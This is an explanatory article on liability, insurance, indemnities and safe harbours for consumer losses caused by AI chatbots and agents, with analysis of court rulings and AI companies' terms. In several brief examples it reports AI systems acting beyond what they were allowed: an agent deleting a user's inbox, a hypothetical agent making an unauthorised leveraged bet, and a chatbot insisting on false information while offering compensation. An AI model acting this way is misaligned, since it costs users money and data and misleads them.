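# Insurance and legal safe harbours for consumer AI mistakes

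## What can insurance, indemnities and safe harbours do about an AI mistake?

Businesses, hospitals, banks and public bodies use AI systems to answer questions, recommend a course of action and carry out transactions. A consumer AI mistake is a wrong statement, recommendation or action by such a system that causes a private person to lose money, health or a legal right. The ordinary law of contract, negligence and consumer protection initially determines who bears the loss, but insurance, contractual promises to bear another party's losses (indemnities) and statutes that protect suppliers who meet set conditions (safe harbours) can change the result. These arrangements affect the consumer's loss very differently, and a safe harbour can leave an insurer with nothing to pay.

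### The parties and the mistakes

The consumer is the private person who relies on the AI system or lets it act. The deployer is the business, professional, bank, hospital or public body that uses the system to deal with consumers. The developer is the company that builds or trains the system. The insurer usually sells its policy to the deployer or developer, so the consumer has no contract with the insurer.

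A chatbot may have two developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the insurance market for AI, distinguishes companies that train general-purpose models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from companies that build products on top of those models. A customer of an airline or a bank typically deals with neither developer, only with the company that deploys the chatbot. But a person who uses ChatGPT at home deals directly with its developer.

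The mistakes fall roughly into three kinds, two of which are wrong information and harmful advice. Wrong information is a false statement of fact, as when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. Harmful advice is guidance that hurts the person who follows it. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The two kinds can overlap. A chatbot that misstates a court deadline to someone who asks what to do next has arguably given both.

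Wrong actions come from AI agents, which do things for a user as well as answer questions. The actuary James Li describes how an agent called OpenClaw permanently deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user who tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, only for the agent to lose the money on a leveraged bet that nobody authorised. Lichtenberg says that, at present, nobody has to repay the user. That is fair if it means that no dedicated guarantee exists, but it overstates the law, because the user may have an ordinary claim against the agent's supplier.

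The kind of mistake matters because insurers sell different policies for different losses. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules for AI agents, assigns bad advice to professional liability or errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a service. It suggests that harm from an agent that drifts from its instructions may need a special AI clause. General liability insurance, which most people think of as business insurance, covers bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as slander and false advertising, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commercial general liability insurance*. A lost refund falls outside these categories and is what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

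### How each tool works

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others. Under the standard general liability wording, quoted by the Texas Supreme Court in *Gilbert Texas Construction, L.P. v. Underwriters at Lloyd's London* (on FindLaw), the insurer promises to pay sums that the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages". So if the deployer owes the consumer nothing in law, the insurer owes nothing either, even if the chatbot was clearly wrong.

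Many policies also include a duty to defend the policyholder, which is wider than the duty to pay damages. In Texas, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, it generally covers groundless and even fraudulent suits, as long as they allege something the policy might cover. An insurer can therefore spend a lot on a deployer's lawyers without paying the consumer anything.

Four terms recur in any discussion of such policies:

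- A deductible is the part of a covered loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything.
- A policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay, usually for all claims in a year and often for each claim as well.
- An exclusion is a clause that takes a stated risk or type of loss out of the cover.
- Subrogation, in the definition of the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, lets an insurer that has paid its own customer recover the money from whoever was responsible, or from that party's insurer.

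An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to bear another's losses or legal claims. Insurers also say they "indemnify" a policyholder when they pay a claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of AI insurance products, lists an indemnity that Google Cloud introduced in 2023 for intellectual property claims. It helps a business customer facing a copyright suit, but not one whose chatbot misquoted a price.

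An indemnity moves a loss between the parties to a contract, so a consumer who is not a party normally cannot claim under it. Its value also depends on the assets of the company that gave it, and that company's own insurer may not cover the promise. General liability policies exclude most liability that a business takes on by contract. The Texas Department of Insurance notes an exception for some promises to cover another party's negligence, but it applies to bodily injury and property damage, not to a promise to reimburse lost money.

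A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from liability or another penalty when it meets certain conditions. Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Safe Harbor?* gives the example of American copyright law, which limits the liability of online services for activities such as storing material at their users' direction. Some safe harbours bar a claim altogether. Others are affirmative defences, which let the defendant win by proving that it met the conditions, even if the claimant has otherwise made out a case. Weaker versions cap the damages, or presume that a supplier who followed a recognised standard took reasonable care. All of them reduce what the consumer can claim, and nobody makes up the difference unless the legislature also sets up a fund.

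First-party cover pays for the holder's own loss, without proof that anyone else is liable. It can be an insurance policy or a guarantee, such as a card issuer's promise to refund a bad purchase. Consumers benefit directly only from cover they hold themselves, and in the AI market the holder is often a business. For example, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists a clause from the insurer Coalition that provides a first-party response to deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of a person's voice or image.

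According to *Acting with AI*, insurance settles "who pays?" and liability law settles "who is responsible and why?". This division fits first-party cover well but liability insurance rather badly, because a liability insurer's payment depends on who is responsible.

### Following a loss of $600

Suppose a woman pays $600 for a hotel room through an online travel agency. She asks the agency's chatbot whether she can cancel for free, and it tells her she can until Thursday night. She cancels on Wednesday, then learns that the booking was never refundable. The hotel keeps the $600. The agency is the deployer, and the software company that built the chatbot is the developer.

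This example assumes that the law makes the agency liable for the chatbot's answer unless a safe harbour applies, and that she presses her claim. It also assumes that any liability insurance the agency has covers this sort of error, with a $250 deductible. Leaving aside premiums and legal costs, the $600 ends up as follows.

| Arrangement | Consumer loses | Agency loses | Developer loses | Insurer loses |
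|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600 | $0 | No insurer |
| Agency has liability insurance | $0 | $250 | $0 | $350 |
| Developer has agreed to indemnify the agency | $0 | $0 | $600 | No insurer |
| Agency has liability insurance and a safe harbour | $600 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Consumer has first-party cover | $0 | $600, after subrogation | $0 | $0, after subrogation |
| Consumer has first-party cover, agency has a safe harbour | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 |

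In this case, the agency's insurance and the developer's indemnity make no difference to the consumer, because she could have recovered the $600 from the agency anyway. They can help consumers indirectly by making it more likely that the supplier can pay, which matters when the supplier is small. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) points out that young companies often provide AI legal help to thousands of users on very little capital, so one systematic error could produce claims far beyond their assets.

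It is optimistic to assume that the woman will press her claim. Amir and colleagues give the example of Joe, whose airline cancels a $50 flight and is reluctant to refund it. A lawyer would cost Joe $500, while the airline, which already retains counsel, pays an extra $10 per case. Joe will probably drop the matter or settle for less than the claim is worth. With a $600 loss and a $500 fee, the woman is only a little better placed. If she gives up, she is $600 out of pocket in every row of the table except the two in which she holds her own cover. Amir and colleagues propose replacing litigation with liability insurance that offers a simple, predetermined route to compensation. For the consumer, this would work much more like first-party cover.

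The deductible could also be much higher than $250. If it were $25,000, the agency would pay the whole $600 itself. Now suppose the chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers and each lost $600, for a total of $600,000. If the policy treats these losses as one, the agency pays the first $25,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $575,000, provided the limit is high enough. If the policy treats each customer's claim as a separate loss, every claim falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. An aggregation clause determines which treatment applies, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers writing AI cover should consider spelling out what makes several claims count as one loss.

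The last two rows differ because of subrogation. An insurer that has paid the woman takes over her claim against the agency, but it gets no better claim than she had. A safe harbour that would have blocked her claim also blocks the insurer's, so the insurer has to recover the cost through its premiums. She still has some reason to be careful with chatbots, because the cover refunds the room but not the lost holiday. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the general point that moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once insured, is typically weaker in first-party cover because the holder also suffers the harms that money does not repair.

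### When a safe harbour leaves the insurer nothing to pay

In the table's fourth row, the consumer loses the full $600 even though the agency has insurance that covers chatbot errors. The insurer agreed to pay the agency's legal liability, and the safe harbour has removed that liability. To the extent that a legislature grants suppliers immunity, it cannot rely on their insurance to protect consumers.

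The *Gilbert* case illustrates this mechanism, although it concerned a flood, not software. Gilbert was the general contractor for a light rail system in Dallas. Heavy rain flooded a building next to the site, and the owner sued on several grounds. Gilbert's work for the transit authority gave it governmental immunity, which defeated every claim except one for breach of its promise to the authority to repair certain damage to neighbouring property. Gilbert settled that claim for $6.175 million and turned to its excess insurer, which provided cover above the main policy. The insurer refused to pay, and in 2010 the Texas Supreme Court agreed with it, because the policy excluded liability that Gilbert had assumed by contract and immunity had already defeated the claims outside the exclusion. The building's owner still received the settlement.

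A deployer could be in a similar position if a statute shielded it from negligence claims but its own terms of service promised to make good its chatbot's errors. It would then owe the customer only because of that promise, and its insurer might invoke a contractual liability exclusion. The result would depend on the policy, and errors and omissions policies have their own wording. According to the opinion on FindLaw, courts elsewhere have read the exclusion more narrowly, applying it only where the policyholder took on somebody else's liability.

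A conditional safe harbour weakens liability insurance less than a blanket one does. If the supplier fails to meet the conditions, the claim can go ahead and the liability policy can cover it. Even if the supplier meets them, the insurer may still have to defend the claim. But the narrower the remaining liability, the less reason an insurer has to inspect the AI system or charge a careless supplier more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the breadth of liability determines how far insurers can act as private regulators. Trout and colleagues favour clearer statutory rules on who is liable, but say these should not displace liability insurance. Their example of what to avoid is blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

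Lawmakers have already tied immunity to insurance for public bodies. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Waiver of immunity through insurance purchase*, a city that buys liability insurance gives up its immunity from tort claims, but only as far as the policy covers them. The insurer may not use the city's immunity to avoid paying. If a jury awards $900,000 against an otherwise immune city whose policy limit is $500,000, the judge must reduce the award to $500,000. The weakness of this rule is that a city can keep its immunity by buying no policy and setting up no equivalent reserve, and the injured person's tort claim then fails.

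## Who bears the loss when no special arrangement applies?

The $600 hotel example assumed that the travel agency was liable for its chatbot's answer. A real customer would have to prove that or bear the loss herself. She could try four main claims. The outlines below apply in common-law systems such as those of Canada and the United States, though the details vary between countries and between American states.

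| Claim | What the consumer has to prove | Does it cover a purely financial loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The supplier owed her a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and she lost out by reasonably relying on it | Yes |
| Breach of contract | The supplier made a binding promise and broke it | Yes |
| Negligence | The supplier owed her a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused her harm | Rarely |
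| Product liability | A defective product injured her or damaged her property | Generally not |

### Four claims over one wrong answer

Negligent misrepresentation fits the hotel case best, but the woman has to show that she would have used the room if the chatbot had given the right answer. She had already paid $600 for a non-refundable room when she asked the chatbot about cancelling, so if she was never going to travel, the wrong answer cost her nothing.

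A contract claim does not depend on carelessness. If the agency made a binding promise of free cancellation, it owes her the value of that promise. But it is hard to show that the chatbot's answer was part of the contract, because she asked after she had booked, the booking terms presumably described the room as non-refundable, and they may also contain a disclaimer about the chatbot. A customer who asks before booking has a better claim.

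A consumer can sue a developer for negligence without having a contract with it. For example, a patient could sue after a badly tested medical chatbot recommended a harmful dose. For pure economic loss, though, courts usually recognise a duty of care only if the parties have a special relationship. Their main worry is that an unlimited number of people could sue over one careless statement. That worry is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but much less convincing for an airline or a travel agency, which knows who its customers are and how much each has paid.

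Under product liability, a consumer usually has to prove that the product was defective, not that the supplier was careless. But courts developed it for things like exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and it generally compensates only for injury and property damage, so it is little help to someone who has lost a refund.

A person who loses a small amount of money is therefore left with claims for misrepresentation or breach of contract, and legal costs are a problem for both, as with Joe's $50 flight. Someone with a serious injury may find a lawyer who will work for a share of the damages, but few lawyers would take a $600 claim on those terms.

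### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known successful claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which was heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body, with no lawyers on either side. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no requests after travel.

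Moffatt bought the outward ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return ticket for C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt did not accept the airline's offer of a C$200 coupon.

Moffatt had not named a legal claim, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable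 submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and would not have flown at the last minute if it meant paying full price.

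In calculating damages, Rivers accepted Moffatt's evidence that an Air Canada employee had quoted about C$380 each way by telephone. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost C$979.48. He subtracted this from the C$1,630.36 he said Moffatt had paid and awarded C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, however, so the award looks C$10 too low.

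The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. This tribunal's small claims decisions do not bind the courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on the terms of its tariff without filing a copy. Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024) quotes the law professor Jeremy Telman, who thought that without the tariff nobody can know whether other passengers would win. The airline also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case offers little guidance on how much testing would count as reasonable care. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

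### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese user was less successful against the company behind a general-purpose chatbot. Song and Wu (2026) give the fullest account in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, whose title describes the case as China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", meaning plausible but invented output. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked the app about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the university's campuses. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the campus as nonexistent, while Li Jiaohao (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the app gave the wrong location for a main campus. Li also reports that the query was for a sibling's application.

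When Liang objected, the app insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied the university's admissions information. Liang then sued in that court for 9,999 yuan.

On 29 December 2025, the court announced that it had rejected his claim, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Some commentators date the ruling to January 2026, when much of the coverage appeared. Neither side appealed.

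On the promise, the court held that an AI system is not a legal person, cannot form a legally binding intention of its own, and could not act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The court left some room for a different result on different facts by noting that this company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions. The company had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output, and ordinary commercial practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on the offer. A shop that deliberately programmed a chatbot to offer refunds would be in a much weaker position.

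The court then had to decide whether Liang needed to prove fault. Under Chinese law a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without fault, but the court classified the chatbot as a service. According to Song and Wu, the court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which an inspector could test its quality, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot adequately foresee or control each answer. The court also said that strict liability might hold back the industry. This last reason is a policy argument that would apply to any young technology. The point about quality standards is harder to dismiss, because people use a chatbot, unlike a kettle, for many different tasks.

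Liang's alleged losses were a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking facts and pursuing his rights. The court treated these as purely economic interests, so the harm alone could not make the company's conduct wrongful, and he had to show that it had breached a duty of care. The court described three such duties:

- The provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with more immediate warnings where important interests are at stake.
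- It must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry to make answers more accurate.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with relevant documents before it answers. The court found that this was enough, although a school leaver might well regard a university application as an important interest that deserved a specific warning rather than a general one. According to CTILS, the court would expect more of a provider in healthcare or psychological counselling.

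Liang would probably have lost the case even if the company had been careless. He offered no valid evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

The two rulings had opposite results mostly because the facts of the cases differed. Both decision-makers looked for fault, and neither accepted that a chatbot could be legally responsible for itself.

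Air Canada was a deployer describing its own fares to its own customer. It set the refund rule, so it was well placed to know the right answer and check that its chatbot gave it. The Hangzhou company was a developer whose app answered questions about everything, including a university it did not run. Moffatt also spent money because of the chatbot's answer, whereas Liang challenged the app's answer in the same conversation and could not show that it had caused him any loss.

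If Moffatt had asked a general-purpose chatbot about Air Canada's fares, the chatbot's developer could have argued that it had no comparable commercial relationship with Moffatt and had warned users about mistakes. If Liang had asked the university's own chatbot and paid a non-refundable application fee because of its answer, his case would have looked much more like Moffatt's. The Hangzhou court's finding about the 100,000 yuan is also consistent with the Canadian decision, because Rivers awarded damages for a misleading statement and never decided whether the chatbot had made a contract.

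In May 2025, a Georgia state court reached a result close to Hangzhou's in *Walters v. OpenAI*, rejecting a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host could not show negligence or recoverable damages. Again the defendant was the developer, and nobody had acted on the mistake.

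There is still disagreement about whether customers should check a chatbot's answers. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to verify a company's chatbot against its website. In a comment alongside Song and Wu's account, the head of the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division urged the public to verify AI answers from several sources and never to follow them blindly. Both positions are defensible for the chatbots in question. The difficult case is an airline that puts a prominent warning above its chatbot and can prove it took the usual technical precautions. The Hangzhou approach would help that airline, but under Rivers's reasoning it would have to explain why it offered customers a source it did not want them to trust.

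### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union treats software as a product, the opposite of the view taken in Hangzhou. Under its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for certain harm from defective software even if it took reasonable care. This applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's system. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this covers businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

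It is less certain that a chatbot's wrong answer makes the software defective. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, pre-publication text) explains its intended effect in recitals. Recital 13 states that information is not a product and that the rules do not apply to the content of files such as e-books. A developer could argue that a false answer is just information. A claimant could reply that the answer results from running the software, which the same recital recognises as a possible cause of damage. The claimant seems to have the better argument when an answer leads to an injury, because recital 32 would keep manufacturers liable when a product designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour causes harm. But the point is open, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will show which software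 errors give a right to compensation.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or after a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under Recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works to benefit from this lower standard. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

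Warnings carry less weight than they did in Hangzhou. A court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, but under recital 31 a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. Developers will presumably try this defence for hallucinations, but it is hard to see how they could succeed when their own warnings describe the problem.

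For most consumer AI mistakes, the bigger obstacle is that the directive covers only certain losses. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A claimant can also recover financial losses that follow from any of these, so someone injured by following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could claim for lost wages. But under recital 24, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Someone who loses the equivalent of a month's pay because a chatbot misquoted a fare could therefore claim nothing under the directive.

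If an AI agent deletes an inbox, as OpenClaw did, the owner's claim depends on how she used the messages and whether she can recover them. If the messages were purely private, their loss could count as destroyed data. If she also used them for work, recital 22 excludes them, although a laptop with the same mixed use would qualify as property. If she can restore everything from a free backup, she may have no material loss to claim.

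Neither Moffatt nor Liang would recover anything under these rules, even though the directive treats software as a product. European consumers still have other remedies, because the directive preserves national claims for breach of contract and for fault. A traveller misled by an airline's chatbot would have to rely on those claims, without the benefit of the directive's rules on evidence.

### Who can use the new rules, and when?

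The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. A chatbot launched before the cut-off does not come under the new rules just because somebody uses it afterwards. But under recital 40, a substantially modified system counts as newly supplied when it is modified, including through an update or the system's continuous learning. Developers update their models often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates are substantial.

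Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it in the official gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a software maker's blog post. As of 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

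These delays matter because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a member state implements it. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured consumer may have to rely on the old product liability law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It aimed to make fault easier to prove and to connect with the harm, but would have left each country to decide what counted as fault and which losses a claimant could recover. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

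Under the proposal, courts could have ordered providers and users of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk to disclose evidence. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. There was also a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. To rely on this presumption, the claimant would have had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output had caused the damage. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only where the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

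This could have helped with purely financial losses, in countries whose fault rules cover them. A bank customer wrongly refused a loan by an AI credit-scoring system is a good example, because credit scoring is generally high-risk and the customer cannot see how the system reached its result. It would have done less for someone in Moffatt's position. An airline's fare chatbot is not normally high-risk, and a screenshot already proves what it answered. The passenger would still have had to show that the airline was careless.

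Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called its withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument does not really address the concern about compensation, because the AI Act mainly sets duties for suppliers that regulators enforce, and a fine paid to a regulator does not reimburse the consumer.

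### Chatbots as products in American courts

American courts have considered whether AI is a product mainly in cases about deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025) summarises her argument as being that the AI was a defectively designed commercial product and not merely a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed.

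In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. She did not extend this to the ideas and expressions in its conversations, a distinction that matters for wrong answers. Her order came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

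A plain factual error could easily fall on the wrong side of Conway's line. Older American law points the same way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's information was not a product and that the publisher was not liable. But the judges distinguished technical tools such as aeronautical charts, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot that recommends a poisonous mushroom looks rather like the encyclopedia, while one that miscalculates a dose from a patient's weight looks more like a faulty technical tool.

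Even a claimant who wins that argument may not recover a purely financial loss, because most American states do not allow product liability claims for money alone under the economic loss rule. A developer may also invoke Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. For an American traveller with a misquoted fare, Moffatt's claim that the airline carelessly misled its customer is a better model than Garcia's product liability claim.

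## What do AI companies promise to pay, and what do they disclaim?

If the woman in the hotel example had asked ChatGPT instead of the travel agency's chatbot whether she could cancel, she would have had a contract with OpenAI. People who use a chatbot directly accept the developer's consumer terms, which limit what users can claim. Businesses that build products on the same models accept different terms, which often include an indemnity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its standard terms to pay for a wrong answer.

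### Warnings and caps in the consumer terms

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that answers may be wrong and agree not to treat them as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar warning and add that a detailed answer can look accurate and still be badly wrong. Anthropic also forbids consumers to rely on its chatbot, Claude, when buying or selling securities. Google (2026) gives no warranty of accuracy and tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice, unless a service's additional terms allow it.

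Microsoft went furthest in disclaiming responsibility. Its terms for the Copilot chatbot, dated 24 October 2025, said Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Microsoft told ITPro that this was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion, and that it would update the wording. The Microsoft Services Agreement also covers some versions of Copilot. Earlier versions of that agreement limited a user's claim to one month's fee, or $10 for a free service. Microsoft's summary of the latest revision, effective 30 September, mentions no change to this limit (Microsoft, 2026).

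The American consumer terms compare as follows.

| Company | Version | Most it will pay | Where disputes go | Must individual users indemnify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Arbitration or small claims court | No, only businesses |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco | Yes |
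| Google | 30 July 2026 | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County | No, only businesses |
| Microsoft | 30 September 2026 (Copilot terms: 24 October 2025) | One month's fee or $10, in earlier versions | Arbitration | Yes, under the Copilot terms |

The caps depend on what the user paid rather than how much she lost. Someone who has subscribed for a year at $20 a month and loses $600 could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google, or $120 from Anthropic. With a free account, she could recover at most $100 from OpenAI or Anthropic, or $200 from Google.

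Customers may recover even less than these figures, because all three companies also exclude indirect and consequential losses. These are, roughly, losses that follow from the customer's particular circumstances, not directly from the breach. A developer could argue that a wasted hotel booking is consequential, and that the only direct loss is the value of a faulty answer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that such disclaimers often leave users with uncompensated losses. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well, so its $100 cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion.

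### Arbitration and indemnities from users

Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker. OpenAI's users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and even those who don't can take an individual claim to a small claims court. The ban on class actions probably matters more for a $600 loss, because 1,000 people who each lose $600 to the same error cannot sue as a group. OpenAI's terms allow similar arbitrations to proceed in batches of up to 50 once 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers have filed within 90 days of each other.

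Microsoft's users also give up class actions. For new cases, Microsoft has replaced the American Arbitration Association with JAMS, another arbitration provider. Google and Anthropic leave consumer disputes to the courts, but only those in their own part of California. That is little better than arbitration for someone in Ohio who has lost $600, although a class action remains possible.

Anthropic and Microsoft require individual users to indemnify them, which could cost a user far more than a wrong answer would. Suppose a man publishes a false accusation that Claude wrote about a local restaurant, and the owner sues both him and Anthropic. Under the consumer terms, he would owe Anthropic its reasonable legal fees and any damages it had to pay. Office Watch's *Six More Warnings Hidden in Copilot's Legal Fine Print* describes a similar clause covering claims that arise from a person's use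 of Copilot's output. OpenAI and Google require an indemnity only from businesses, which seems more defensible, since few individuals will know about the risk or have insurance against it.

OpenAI has kept adding disclaimers as it moves into new markets. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, although OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. The terms also state that its financial products are for information only. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company terms, recorded the financial clause in September.

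By mid-October, OpenAI had added a clause on AI agents to its service terms. Under it, users are responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases, and must raise errors promptly with the bank or payment provider. American Express has a guarantee for purchases by agents, but OpenAI's terms contain no such promise.

### How the business indemnities work

The one substantial promise AI companies make to business customers is to protect them from intellectual property claims. According to an article on Mondaq, GitHub offered a limited version of this protection in June 2022 for code written by its Copilot tool. Microsoft later made a copyright commitment for its own Copilot products, and OpenAI said it would defend ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers (those who connect their own software to its models).

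Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, show how such an indemnity works:

1. An outsider claims that the customer's paid use of Claude, or Claude's output, violates the outsider's intellectual property rights. A claim about the data that Anthropic used to train Claude counts too.
2. The customer promptly tells Anthropic, cooperates, and lets it run the defence. If the customer is late or uncooperative, Anthropic can refuse to pay only if this materially harmed the defence.
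3. Anthropic pays for the defence and for any resulting judgment, or for an award under a settlement it has approved. The customer can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing.

The promise covers the customer, its personnel and its successors, but not the consumers who use the customer's product. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to the output, or from combining the output with other technology. It also does not pay if the customer should have known that its use infringed somebody's rights. A travel agency that pasted a rival's guidebook into Claude and published a lightly reworded version would not be covered. Further exclusions apply to trademarks and patented inventions.

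OpenAI has similar exclusions, and also does not protect customers that ignored or switched off relevant safety, filtering or citation features. Its output indemnity covers API customers and the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. It does not cover ChatGPT Business, beta services or a feature that generates synthetic voices.

OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer combined the output with products that OpenAI did not provide. This exclusion could remove much of the protection, because a travel agency's chatbot, for example, will almost always combine the model's output with the agency's own booking system. OpenAI may not intend to read the clause so literally, but a cautious customer would want written confirmation of that.

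Customers also need to watch for changes to the terms. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports an unannounced change in June, when Microsoft dropped a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom chatbots and agents.

### Who pays for a factual error?

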